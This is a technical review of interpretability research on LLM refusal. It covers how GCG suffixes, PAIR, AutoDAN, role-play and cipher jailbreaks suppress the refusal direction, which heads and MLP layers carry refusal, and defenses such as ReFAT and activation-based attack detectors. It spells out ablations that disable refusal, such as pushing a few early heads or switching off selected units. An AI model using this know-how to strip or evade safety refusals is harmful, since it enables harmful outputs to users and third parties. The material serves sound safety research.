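### Does lost attention explain all of the lost signal?

The invented head wrote less because its suffix contributed nothing to refusal, but a real suffix has vectors of its own, and the head copies those too. In the earlier formula for tracing a head's write back to its tokens, each token $j$ adds $A_{nj}\,(q_h\cdot x_j)$, and the suffix tokens add terms of their own. For the invented head, $q_h\cdot x_j$ is 5 for the request and 0 for the template. The suffix has 84 percent of the attention, so its own value decides the result:

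| Refusal the head would write from the suffix alone | Total write |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −0.3 |

In the first row, the suffix takes just as much attention, but the head writes slightly more refusal than the 3.7 it wrote without a suffix. A head that attends less to the request writes less refusal only if the suffix supplies little in its place. The top eight heads in Qwen 1.8B wrote much less, so their suffix must have supplied little. The experiment does not show whether that suffix contributed nothing or pushed against refusal.

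Yin and colleagues tested several kinds of attack, including GCG suffixes, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They paired each plain harmful request with its attacked version and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked one. Out of about 10,000 attacks, 378 pairs remained for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. In each model, about 20 attention heads wrote toward refusal on the plain requests but did so much less under attack.

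They then split each head's write between the tokens of the request and the tokens of the attack. For a token $k$ with attention weight $A_{nk}$ and refusal projection $p_k$, the contribution is

$$z_k = A_{nk}\cdot\frac{p_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's projection on harmless prompts. In the suppressed heads, the attack tokens had a median contribution of about −1.5. The request tokens contributed about as much in these heads as in another group of heads that attacks made more active, so the request was not what set the two groups apart. In that other group, the attack tokens had a median of about +1.5, which bears on whether the model still recognizes the harm.

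This suggests that what the attack text contributes matters, as well as how much attention it takes. But a token can have a negative $z_k$ without pushing against refusal, because the formula subtracts the harmless average. Suppose a head's projection on harmless prompts averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attack token with a projection of 0 and 75 percent of the attention then scores 0.75 × (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1.5, although it writes nothing along the refusal direction. The result could therefore reflect attack text that merely lacks a refusal signal. The result also pools suffixes with other attacks that surround the request with long passages of text.

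The defense by Ben-Tov and colleagues shrinks the selected contributions after the softmax, so the request does not regain the attention removed from the suffix in the same head. In the invented head, the request would keep its 11 percent and its 0.6 units. The defense still made most of the successful attacks fail in real models, so what the heads copy from the suffix probably contributes to the attacks, beyond the effect of drawing attention away from the request.

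There are two other explanations. Weakening the suffix's contribution in one layer changes the query vectors in later layers, so later heads may attend to the request again. The remaining refusal signal may also be larger after normalization, because the suffix now adds a smaller vector to the residual stream. A large suffix vector could also lower the stream's cosine similarity with the refusal direction even if the heads wrote as much of that direction as before, although in Qwen 1.8B the heads also wrote less of it.

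The meaning of the added words can also matter. Yeo and colleagues could not get GCG to work on Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, so they used readable suffixes that frame the request differently. Ben-Tov and colleagues did obtain working GCG suffixes for both models. The full readable suffixes reduced the activity of Yeo and colleagues' refusal features by 72 percent in Gemma and 35 percent in Llama, while reversing the harm features reduced it by about half in each model.

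In one Gemma example, the refusal features dropped sharply at a single framing word. Reversing the harm features after that word suppressed the refusal features little further, perhaps because the word and the harm features act on refusal by the same route, or because there was less signal left to remove. Yeo and colleagues did not measure attention, so the word could have worked by drawing attention, by changing what the heads copied, or both.

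A direct test would keep the attention weights from a successful attack but replace the vectors that the heads copy from the suffix with those from a random suffix. A second run would keep the adversarial suffix's vectors but use the attention weights from the random-suffix run. If the refusal signal stayed low in the first case and recovered in the second, lost attention would explain most of the effect. None of these studies ran this test on the heads that write the refusal direction, so the evidence supports lost attention as a major cause but doesn't show that it is the only one.

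## Does the model still recognize a harmful request when a suffix works?

A suffix could suppress the refusal signal in two ways. It might hide the harm, so that the model represents a request for bomb instructions much like a request for a recipe. Or the model might still represent the request as harmful, while the suffix stops that information from producing the refusal signal. A defense that monitors the model's internal harm signal can work only in the second case.

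An adversarial suffix might hide the harm in a request from the model, or it might only block the refusal signal. In both cases, the signal should fall at the last template token. Putting it back should also restore refusal, because adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. Measures of harmfulness should drop to about the level seen for harmless requests if the suffix hides the harm, but stay high if it only blocks the signal.

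### Two early results that seem to conflict

*Representation Engineering* (2023) suggests that the model still recognizes a harmful request when a suffix works, but that the signal is blocked before it causes a refusal. In Vicuna 13B, a harmfulness direction derived from pairs of harmful and harmless instructions told new instructions apart with over 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent after the addition of either a hand-written jailbreak, which got past refusal about half the time, or an adversarial suffix, which nearly always did. Arditi and colleagues noted the contrast with their own result in Qwen 1.8B Chat, where a suffix heavily suppressed the refusal direction.

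Both results can be right. Harmfulness and refusal have partly separate directions, and the two studies also measured different things. A classifier's accuracy depends on whether harmful requests still score above harmless ones, while Arditi and colleagues measured how strong the signal was. For example, an attack might lower the harm signal from 10 to 4 on harmful requests and from 2 to 0 on harmless ones. A classifier comparing attacked requests would still rank every pair correctly, even though an attacked harmful request would score only 2 above an ordinary harmless one, down from 8.

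Some jailbreaks may make Vicuna 13B less able to recognize a harmful request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how strongly models represented harmfulness at the end of the instruction and found that successful jailbreaks weakened this representation significantly in most of them. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But an attack can work without a large drop, since one jailbreak on Qwen 14B weakened the representation only a little and still succeeded 97 percent of the time.

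Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix cannot change the vectors at the request tokens. Any harm signal there survives, and it can be lost only at later tokens. Prefilling acts after the whole prompt, so it leaves even the harm representation at the last prompt token unchanged, as *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out.

### Four attacks with a similar effect

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. These were GCG suffixes, PAIR (a second language model keeps rewriting the request), AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm searches for a working prompt) and templates written by people. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the change in activation that each attack caused at the end of the user's turn:

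$$s^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D}\left(x^{\ell}(\text{attacked } p) - x^{\ell}(p)\right)$$

All four shifts pointed away from the refusal direction, and their cosine similarity to its negative was well above a random direction's. Yu and colleagues then reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests, which sharply reduced the success of all four attacks.

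They concluded that attacks make harmful requests look more benign to the model. But their result would also fit a model that still recognizes the harm and fails to refuse. A difference-in-means direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, so restoring it should bring back refusals in both cases.

They also used the finding to build a training method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). It fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from its activations in some of the training passes, and to keep answering harmless ones, so the model must learn to refuse on other evidence. Adversarial training usually searches for a damaging input or perturbation at each step. ReFAT erases the refusal direction instead, so it needs about 1.5 forward passes per step, compared with 2,566 for a method that generates suffixes during training.

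These are the attack success rates before and after ReFAT:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Refusal direction erased | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

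After refusal training on the same data without the erasure, GCG's success rate against Llama 3 was 28.3 percent. Two other adversarial training methods held it to 9.1 and 11.8 percent, slightly better than ReFAT, but left the model much more vulnerable to erasure of the refusal direction.

The last row is most relevant to the two accounts. After ReFAT, the models rarely gave harmful answers even with the refusal direction erased, so their activations must contain evidence of harm outside that direction. The training may have created or strengthened some of this evidence, so the result doesn't show how much of it an ordinary chat model has. Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama 3, especially ones that made the model reply in another language or a colloquial style. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions.

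### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues looked for the source of the refusal signal that remains in the middle layers after a successful attack. They took the refusal direction from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and layer 14 of Llama 2 7B and traced it back through the heads with the method described earlier. This gives each head up to that layer its own version of the direction. A head's score on a prompt is how much of that version its output contains at the end of the prompt.

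They collected scores on harmless requests, on plain harmful requests and on the successful attacks from the previous section, which included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and prompts filled with examples of compliance. To compare two sets of scores, they estimated the distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ and calculated how much they overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\, ds$$

The value is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. Yin and colleagues kept the heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless requests, then checked how attacks changed their scores:

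| Heads | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, little changed by attacks | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, suppressed by attacks | 21 | 20 |
| Respond to harm, strengthened by attacks | 17 | 19 |

More than 60 percent of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened ones are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend on the cutoff. In Llama 3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, and a cutoff of 0.6 gives 45 and 51.

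Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by pushing the heads' outputs away from refusal while the models processed ordinary harmful requests. Pushing eight heads raised the share of harmful answers from about zero to 95.0 percent in Llama 3 and 81.6 percent in Llama 2. Pushing about 20 random heads produced only 4.0 and 10.2 percent, respectively. Interfering with a few early heads is enough to prevent most refusals, although the push may be stronger than what real attacks do to those heads. The researchers do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

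They then suppressed the strengthened heads during successful attacks. In Llama 2, the average absolute activation in the middle layers was 0.397 on plain harmful requests. The attack reduced it by 44 percent to 0.222, and suppressing the heads reduced it further to 0.181. The heads therefore accounted for 18 percent of the activity that remained under attack, compared with 14 percent in Llama 3, and most of the rest comes from other components. Because the average uses absolute values, it also counts activity that pushes against refusal.

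Yin and colleagues call the strengthened heads "safety-aligned" and take them as a sign that the model still represents the harm. However, the split between request and attack tokens in the previous section showed that the attack text strengthens these heads. They might be responding to the strangeness or wording of the attack rather than to the request. The heads that attacks barely change are better evidence of continued recognition, since their scores for an attacked request are similar to those for a plain harmful one. The researchers did not intervene on those heads.

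The pattern also appeared in Llama 3 70B, which had 62 suppressed and 83 strengthened heads, but only 40 attacks qualified for the analysis. Pushing eight heads against refusal hardly affected this model. It took about 40 heads to make it answer nearly all harmful requests.

### Detecting attacks from the remaining signal

If harmfulness remains detectable inside the model, a monitor should be able to catch attacks that the model fails to refuse. Yin and colleagues built a detector that needs no training beyond choosing its settings. It projects component outputs onto the refusal direction, scales them by their values on harmless prompts, and averages the highest scores. For Llama 3 8B, it averages the top 875 of 1,055 candidate components, rather than relying specifically on the strengthened heads.

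They tested the activation-based detector on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, using macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.888 overall with Llama 3 8B's activations and 0.752 with Llama 2 7B's. WildGuard, a model trained to spot harmful content, scored 0.880. The gain over a model's own refusals was largest on some collections of attacks. On SALAD-Bench, Gemma 2B's refusals scored 0.270 as a detector, and its activations scored 0.976.

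The results were weaker on a version of HarmBench that includes suffix attacks. The detector scored 0.891 against 0.864 for Llama 3's own refusals, but only 0.797 against 0.832 for Llama 2's. It also flagged 58 percent of a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, although Llama 3 did worse on that set. The activations contain information that the models don't use, but some of it may reflect alarming wording rather than harm.

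### Harm features in Gemma and Llama

Yeo and colleagues compared harm features with refusal features on requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset in which harmful requests are disguised as innocent ones. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each answered about 70 percent of them. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the requests to make the harm explicit again and kept the cases in which the model refused the explicit version. They then measured how much lower each group of features was on the disguised request:

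| Model | Result of the disguised request | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack failed | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, the harm features hardly changed even when the attack worked, which fits the blocked-signal account. In Gemma, they lost about half their activation, so the suffix seems to have disguised part of the harm. However, most of Gemma's drop came from the final template tokens, and the researchers had chosen all these features for their closeness to the refusal direction. Gemma's harm features may therefore be partly involved in refusal itself. They also dropped by 30 percent in failed attacks, so Gemma can lose much of this signal and still refuse.

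A linear probe trained on plain harmful and harmless requests may not support the Llama result, because it could have labeled almost everything harmful. Of the disguised requests that Llama had answered, the probe labeled 97 percent harmful, and the random control labeled 99 percent harmful.

### How the answer changes with the attack

Whether the model still recognizes a harmful request depends at least as much on the type of attack as on the model. *HARC* projected successful jailbreaks onto separate harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A persona prompt suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Requests rewritten by PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal direction stayed active. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. The PAIR result fits neither account well, since the models complied even though the refusal direction was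 active at the end of the prompt.

Harm recognition came back once the models began to reply. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the persona and PAIR attacks produced activations like those of ordinary harmful text, and the code attack produced a weaker harm signal. The researchers used this finding in a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions in both prompt and reply, so that recognizing harm should trigger refusal. In Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 47 to 6 percent, but the code attack's fell only from 35 to 29 percent. This difference would be expected if the method needs an existing harm signal. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered PAIR's success rate to 5 percent, so linking the directions may not have caused the improvement against PAIR.

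Role play gives the clearest case of a blocked signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests and closely matched benign ones inside four role-play scenarios. Across four models, average refusal of the harmful requests fell from between 41 and 99 percent to at most about 10 percent. The researchers took the average difference $r$ between harmful and benign activations without role play and the same difference $\delta$ with it, and calculated how much of the original difference remained:

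$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means that the difference kept its full strength along the original direction. When role play turned a refusal into an answer, $\rho$ in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. When the model still refused, $\rho$ at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So when role play worked, the model still distinguished harmful from benign requests at the request tokens, but this distinction mostly did not reach the start of the reply. These figures come from the three models that still refused some requests under role play.

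Adding the missing difference back at the opening tokens restored refusal, and in the best settings it did so on every request. Chowdhury and colleagues derived and tested that edit on the same requests, so they treat it as exploratory. Related edits also worked on held-out requests, but one of them raised refusal of benign requests by 87 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B. Such edits push the model toward refusal in general and do not show that it again judges the request to be harmful.

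*HARC* and the role-play study did not test optimized suffixes. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did, by comparing activations with and without a GCG suffix at the last template token, just before the model's reply. In several models, the suffix shifted activations toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling requests written in cipher. This counts against the simplest hidden-harm account, in which a suffix makes a harmful request look like any harmless one. But a vector for generating harmful content could reflect the reply the model is about to give rather than a judgment that the request is harmful.

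## How concentrated are the write and read pathways?

Refusal could depend on a few components or on many that each contribute a little. Ranking components by how much they write to the refusal direction does not show which is true, because a model may still refuse without its strongest writer. In OLMo-3, it takes 67 heads to account for 80 percent of the writing, but the outputs of six heads were enough to make Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Several groups have therefore disabled or edited components, singly and together, to find out how many refusal needs. Their answers range from one head to nearly half of the components before the middle of the network.

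### One attention head in Llama 2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, reported the most concentrated mechanism. They gave each attention head a score called Ships (Safety Head Important Score), which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request $q$ change when the researchers disable head $h$:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q)\,\|\,p_{-h}(q)\big)$$

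Here $p_{-h}$ is the probabilities without the head. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, but it does not show in which direction the probabilities moved. Zhou and colleagues assume that a chat model is so likely to refuse a harmful request that any large change is a move toward compliance.

They disabled heads in two ways. The first method made each position in a head attend equally to itself and every earlier token. The head still wrote to the residual stream, but only an average over those tokens. The second method shrank the head's output almost to zero.

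For each harmful request, the researchers flattened the head with the highest score on that request. This raised the share of harmful answers from 4 to 64 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna 7B. The top head can differ between requests, so these figures do not measure the effect of removing one fixed head.

The researchers used a second version of the score to pick heads for a whole set of requests. It compares the model's final-layer activations with and without each head. Disabling one head chosen this way raised the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 by 63 percentage points on one benchmark and 58 on another. With three heads disabled, it rose by 72 and 68 points. Disabling larger groups raised it less, because the model began to write nonsense, which the researchers did not count as a harmful answer. When they flattened each of the 1,024 heads in turn, most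 made no difference, and head 26 of layer 2 had the largest effect.

Shrinking the output gave a very different result. Disabling one to five heads chosen for a whole set of requests changed the rate of harmful answers by between −1 and 3 percentage points. The two methods' top-ten lists also had almost no heads in common.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract the harmful content of a request, and suggest that redundancy in the model hides their importance when their output is removed. The flattened head may instead cause the damage itself, because it writes a vector that the model does not normally produce, and from layer 2 that vector reaches nearly every later component. Under either explanation, Llama 2 can refuse without what these heads normally write. Scores on general question-answering tasks fell only a little, so the damage seems fairly specific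 to refusal. Yin and colleagues found something similar when they pushed eight heads, most of them probably early ones, against refusal.

Another experiment suggests that the heads acquire their role mostly during pretraining. Zhou and colleagues replaced only the chat model's attention parameters with the base model's, and the resulting model was nearly as safe as the original. This fits the finding that safety training strengthens writing to the refusal direction more in MLP layers than in attention.

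*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also argues that a small subset of heads is responsible for a model's safety behavior, using the refusal direction to choose which heads to disable. It reports that successful jailbreaks often work by suppressing or bypassing those heads, and proposes a training method that spreads safety behavior over more heads. If that method works, training partly determines how concentrated refusal is.

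### Learned switches for heads and neurons

Scoring heads one at a time can miss groups that work together. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for such groups directly. They multiplied the output of every attention head and every neuron (a single unit inside an MLP layer) by a switch that is either on or off:

$$m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(z_u) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

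Training adjusts the number $z_u$ for each unit $u$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers treated the jump as having a slope of 1 during training. They trained two sets of switches at once, with a penalty for overlap between them. One set defines a large network that keeps its general abilities but answers harmful requests, and the other defines a small network that still refuses.

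For the large network in Llama 3.1 8B, the search turned off 3.03 percent of the attention heads, or about 31 of 1,024, and 0.79 percent of the neurons. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.8 to 96.9 percent on requests like those used in the search, and from 7.9 to 81.5 percent on a separate benchmark. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 69.7 to 64.2 percent, so these units also contribute to other tasks. In Qwen3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell less, from 77.1 to 74.9 percent.

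The small network for Llama kept only 0.32 percent of the heads, about three, and 1.38 percent of the neurons. It gave no harmful answers, and Yu, Fu and colleagues call it sufficient for refusal. The evidence for this is thin because they scored the network by its harmful answers to harmful requests, and a network that refused everything or produced gibberish would also score zero. With about three heads left to move information between tokens, the network probably could not tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

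When the search could turn off only heads, it removed 8.89 percent of them, about 91, and the model still answered only 60.2 percent of the harmful requests. When it could turn off only neurons, it removed 0.32 percent of them, which is still more than a thousand, and the model answered 96.1 percent. This suggests that refusal in this model depends more on particular neurons than on particular heads, as one would expect if many heads supply the signal and MLP layers turn it into words.

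The search looks for any set of units whose removal makes the model comply, so it could find units the model normally uses to refuse or units whose removal happens to disrupt refusal.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

Frank proposes a circuit in which a gate head in the middle of the network responds to sensitive content and starts a refusal signal. Later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the signal on its way to the output. The gate can have a large influence while writing very little itself.

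Frank looked for such a head in Qwen3-8B in several steps, pairing each sensitive prompt with a matched ordinary one. Direct attribution to output tokens, computed for all 1,152 heads, did not single out head 17 of layer 17, which Frank eventually identified as the gate. It ranked 149th on 24 prompt pairs and 292nd on 120.

Next, Frank weakened a sensitive-minus-ordinary direction inside each candidate head and measured how much more likely the model's ordinary answer became. Weakening it in head 7 of layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8 percent of the gap between the sensitive and the ordinary prompt. The gate ranked sixth, at 1.8 percent.

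Activation patching then singled out the gate. For the ten heads with the largest effects in the previous step, Frank swapped the head's output between the two prompts and measured necessity and sufficiency. An amplifier should show necessity but little sufficiency, because it strengthens a signal without starting one. A gate should show both, so Frank combined the two averages:

$$T_h = [\bar N_h]_+ \, [\bar S_h]_+$$

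The brackets replace negative values with zero. Head 17 of layer 17 had the highest $T_h$ of the ten, but its necessity was only 1.13 percent of the gap and its sufficiency 0.34 percent. To test whether these small effects were noise, Frank randomly flipped the signs of the paired measurements 10,000 times. None of the random results reached the observed value, which was about 70 times their average, so the effect is real but tiny. Frank did not run the swap on the other 1,142 heads, and a stronger gate could exist among them.

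In the last step, disabling the gate made five of six later heads contribute less to refusal words. The sixth contributed more, which may be a form of compensation. The attention patterns are also consistent with this account. The gate attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched prompts. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting tokens, so they appear to pick up a signal that earlier components have already moved there.

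The Qwen experiment provides less evidence about refusal than its design suggests. It paired prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China with ordinary versions about similar events elsewhere, such as the Berlin Wall in place of Tiananmen Square. Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, 8 of them about Tiananmen, and gave slanted, evasive or factual answers to most of the others. The gate may therefore steer the model away from its ordinary answer whether or not it refuses.

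Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B provide a better test, because Frank used harmful requests for both:

| Model | Gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by disabling the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The contrast between an inconspicuous gate and strong amplifiers is clearest in Qwen, because in Phi and Gemma the gate head also had the largest effect when Frank weakened the direction inside it. Even in Gemma, swapping the gate's output leaves more than 90 percent of the gap.

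MLP layers account for part of the rest. In Qwen, they supplied about 23 percent of the direct attribution on varied prompts and about 61 percent on prompts about a single topic. Swapping the output of the strongest MLP layers moved an internal refusal measure by 5.2 to 8.7 units, compared with about 2 units for the gate.

### What happens to the replies

Frank also tested whether these internal effects change what the models write. In Phi-4-mini, an automated check counted refusals of 30 harmful requests under several interventions. In a later test, people labeled 33 replies for each condition without knowing which intervention had produced them:

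| Heads disabled or weakened in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automated count | Refusals, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
| Gate head only | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | not tested | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top heads from several layers | not tested | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads from several layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

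Intervening on the gate alone made almost no difference, and neither did intervening on groups of heads within one layer. Refusal fell sharply only when Frank intervened in several layers at once. Intervening on the group of ten heads left 8 refusals in 33 replies, and intervening on the group of 26 left 14, but this difference could be chance. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 of 30, although Gemma's gate had the highest necessity score of the three models.

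Phi's gate had a much larger effect when Frank added its output than when he removed it. Frank gave the model harmful requests in a letter-substitution cipher that the prompt explained. Phi mostly tried to decode the text, and the automated check found no refusals in 120 replies. Frank then replaced the gate head's output at the last prompt token with its output on the plain-text version of the same request. Phi refused 58 of the 120, by the same check. In Qwen3-8B, the same procedure with up to ten heads produced no refusals, but Qwen also refused few of the plain-text prompts.

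In nine other models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, Frank looked for candidate heads but did not test whether later heads depended on them. The best candidate in each had a necessity of 1.0 to 4.7 percent. Frank also compared four pairs of smaller and larger models of the same generation, and in every pair the strongest single-head effect was smaller in the larger model. Between the two Phi models, it fell by a factor of about 17. This could mean that larger models spread refusal over more heads, which would agree with Yin and colleagues' finding that it took about 40 heads instead of eight to break refusal in Llama 3 70B. It could also mean that the selection procedure works less well on larger models.

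### Finding a small set of sublayers

Siu and colleagues erased the refusal direction from the outputs of selected attention sublayers and MLP layers, rather than from the residual stream. They looked for the smallest set of these components that would preserve the effect of erasing the direction.

Siu and colleagues could not test every subset of the 39 components, since there are more than 500 billion. They started with an edited set containing all the components upstream of the chosen layer and dropped them one at a time, in two stages. In the first stage, they measured the average projection of harmful prompts onto the refusal direction at the chosen layer. At each step they dropped the component whose removal from the set changed this projection least, and they stopped before the set lost more than 5 percent of the full reduction in projection. In the second stage, they dropped the component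 whose removal least reduced the share of harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard 3, until any further removal would have lowered that share by more than 5 percentage points.

The table shows the sets that remained. The full effect is the share of harmful answers after erasing the direction from the stream at the chosen layer. The last column gives the share of harmful answers when the researchers edited only the components that the procedure had eliminated:

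| Model | Components upstream | Components kept | Share of full effect | Harmful answers, editing only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 13 (48%) | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 11 (38%) | 97% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 (28%) | 91% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 10 (29%) | 101% | 17.8% |

Refusal mostly fails without what the kept components write along the direction, so together they are necessary. They are also nearly enough to sustain refusal in Gemma and Phi, which kept refusing when the eliminated components could not write the direction (last column). Qwen and Mistral depend partly on the eliminated components too, and Siu and colleagues conclude that these two models encode refusal more redundantly.

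Of the 45 components in the four sets, 32 are MLP layers, although attention sublayers make the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. This is probably because MLP layers write a steady signal on every prompt. Erasure removes that signal, while the comparison with harmless prompts cancels it out.

The kept set may also be more specific to refusal than the full set. In Phi-4-mini, erasing the direction from every upstream component lowered MMLU accuracy by 22.4 points, while editing only the kept components, along about half of the stream's coordinates, lowered it by 2.0 points. So some of what the other components write along the direction seems to serve purposes besides refusal.

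One weakness of the design is that Siu and colleagues chose the layer for each model by comparing success rates on the full test set of 512 prompts, then reported their main results on the same prompts. They chose the sets of components on separate validation prompts. Picking the best layer on the test set makes the full effect look slightly larger than it would on new prompts, which would tend to lower the reported percentages.

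### Redundancy among the components

Siu and colleagues' first elimination round shows how much the components overlap. When they edited the whole starting set, leaving any one component unedited hardly changed the share of harmful answers in any of the four models. Individual components mattered only after the procedure had removed many others from the set.

The order of removal affects the final set, so there is no unique smallest set. In 55 to 73 percent of the steps, at least two components were tied for the smallest loss, within half a percentage point. When the researchers broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 components in each model appeared in every resulting set, while 3 to 9 others appeared in only some. The share of harmful answers varied by less than 3 percentage points between sets.

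The set size also depends on when the elimination stops. When Siu and colleagues loosened the threshold in the first stage, Phi's set shrank from 11 to 7 components and harmful answers fell from 92 to 74 percent. Qwen's set shrank from 12 components, in a repeat run of the original setting, to 9, and harmful answers fell from 89 to 69 percent. These drops of 18 and 20 points contradict the paper's statement that results stayed within about five points across all the thresholds tried. Smaller sets still have much of the effect, so the reported sizes reflect a gradual trade-off between size and effect rather than a sharp boundary around the mechanism.

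### Disabling one component at a time

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* argues against a compact circuit. It reports that setting the output of any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B to zero did not change the refusal rate on harmful requests. Disabling all the heads in a middle layer also left the rate at 100 percent.

The model still refused, which would also happen if the intervention failed to run, so the researcher checked its effect on the model's next-token scores. Disabling one head clearly changed the scores, and disabling a whole attention sublayer changed them about five times as much, so the intervention worked.

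Heavier damage made the model incoherent. Disabling attention in the first layer reduced the count of refusal phrases to zero, but the replies were gibberish. With attention disabled in every layer, the model produced the same meaningless string for every prompt, harmful or harmless.

The researcher repeated the layer test in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training, on 16 harmful requests. Disabling attention in the first layer lowered refusal from 100 to 69 percent, but the replies also became less coherent. Disabling it in any of the other 39 layers left refusal near its original level.

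The paper concludes that refusal is not concentrated in a small set of the heads and layers it tested, though it says refusal could still be concentrated in a small set of MLP neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. But disabling components one at a time can show only that no single component is necessary. A small group could still carry most of the signal.

The result is closer to Zhou and colleagues' findings than it appears from their headline figures. When they chose heads in Llama 2 for a whole set of requests, shrinking the heads' output almost to zero also made no difference. Refusal collapsed when a head stayed active but attended to everything equally, which *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* did not test.

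### Counting by removal and by insertion

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between tests. Suppose ten heads each write 1 unit of refusal on a harmful request and nothing on a harmless one, and the model refuses when the total is at least 4. Attribution divides the credit evenly among the ten heads. Disabling any one head leaves 9 units, so no single head is necessary. Refusal stops only when at least seven heads are disabled, but copying the outputs of four heads into a harmless run causes refusal. Researchers could report that refusal depends on ten, seven, four or no heads, and each report would be correct for its test.

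Real models show the same gap between removal and insertion tests. The six heads in Llama 2 could cause refusal, as could the gate in Phi, but both models still refused without them. Refusal therefore tends to look more concentrated in insertion tests than in removal tests.

Unlike the ten equal heads, the components that write the refusal direction contribute unequally. In Gemma and Phi, Siu and colleagues could stop the eliminated components from writing the direction and lose almost no refusals, although those components outnumbered the kept ones at least slightly. A core of about a dozen sublayers supplies most of what refusal needs, and losing any one component in that core matters much less than losing several.

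### Heads, sublayers, neurons and features

The studies also count different things. SafeSeek's 3 percent of heads is about 31 heads, while Siu and colleagues' 28 to 48 percent of components is 10 to 13 sublayers. The second figure may make refusal look less concentrated than it is, because an attention sublayer contains all the heads of its layer, and perhaps only one or two of them write refusal. The sublayers could also contain many heads that each write it weakly, as in OLMo-3. Siu and colleagues did not divide the sublayers into heads, so either is possible.

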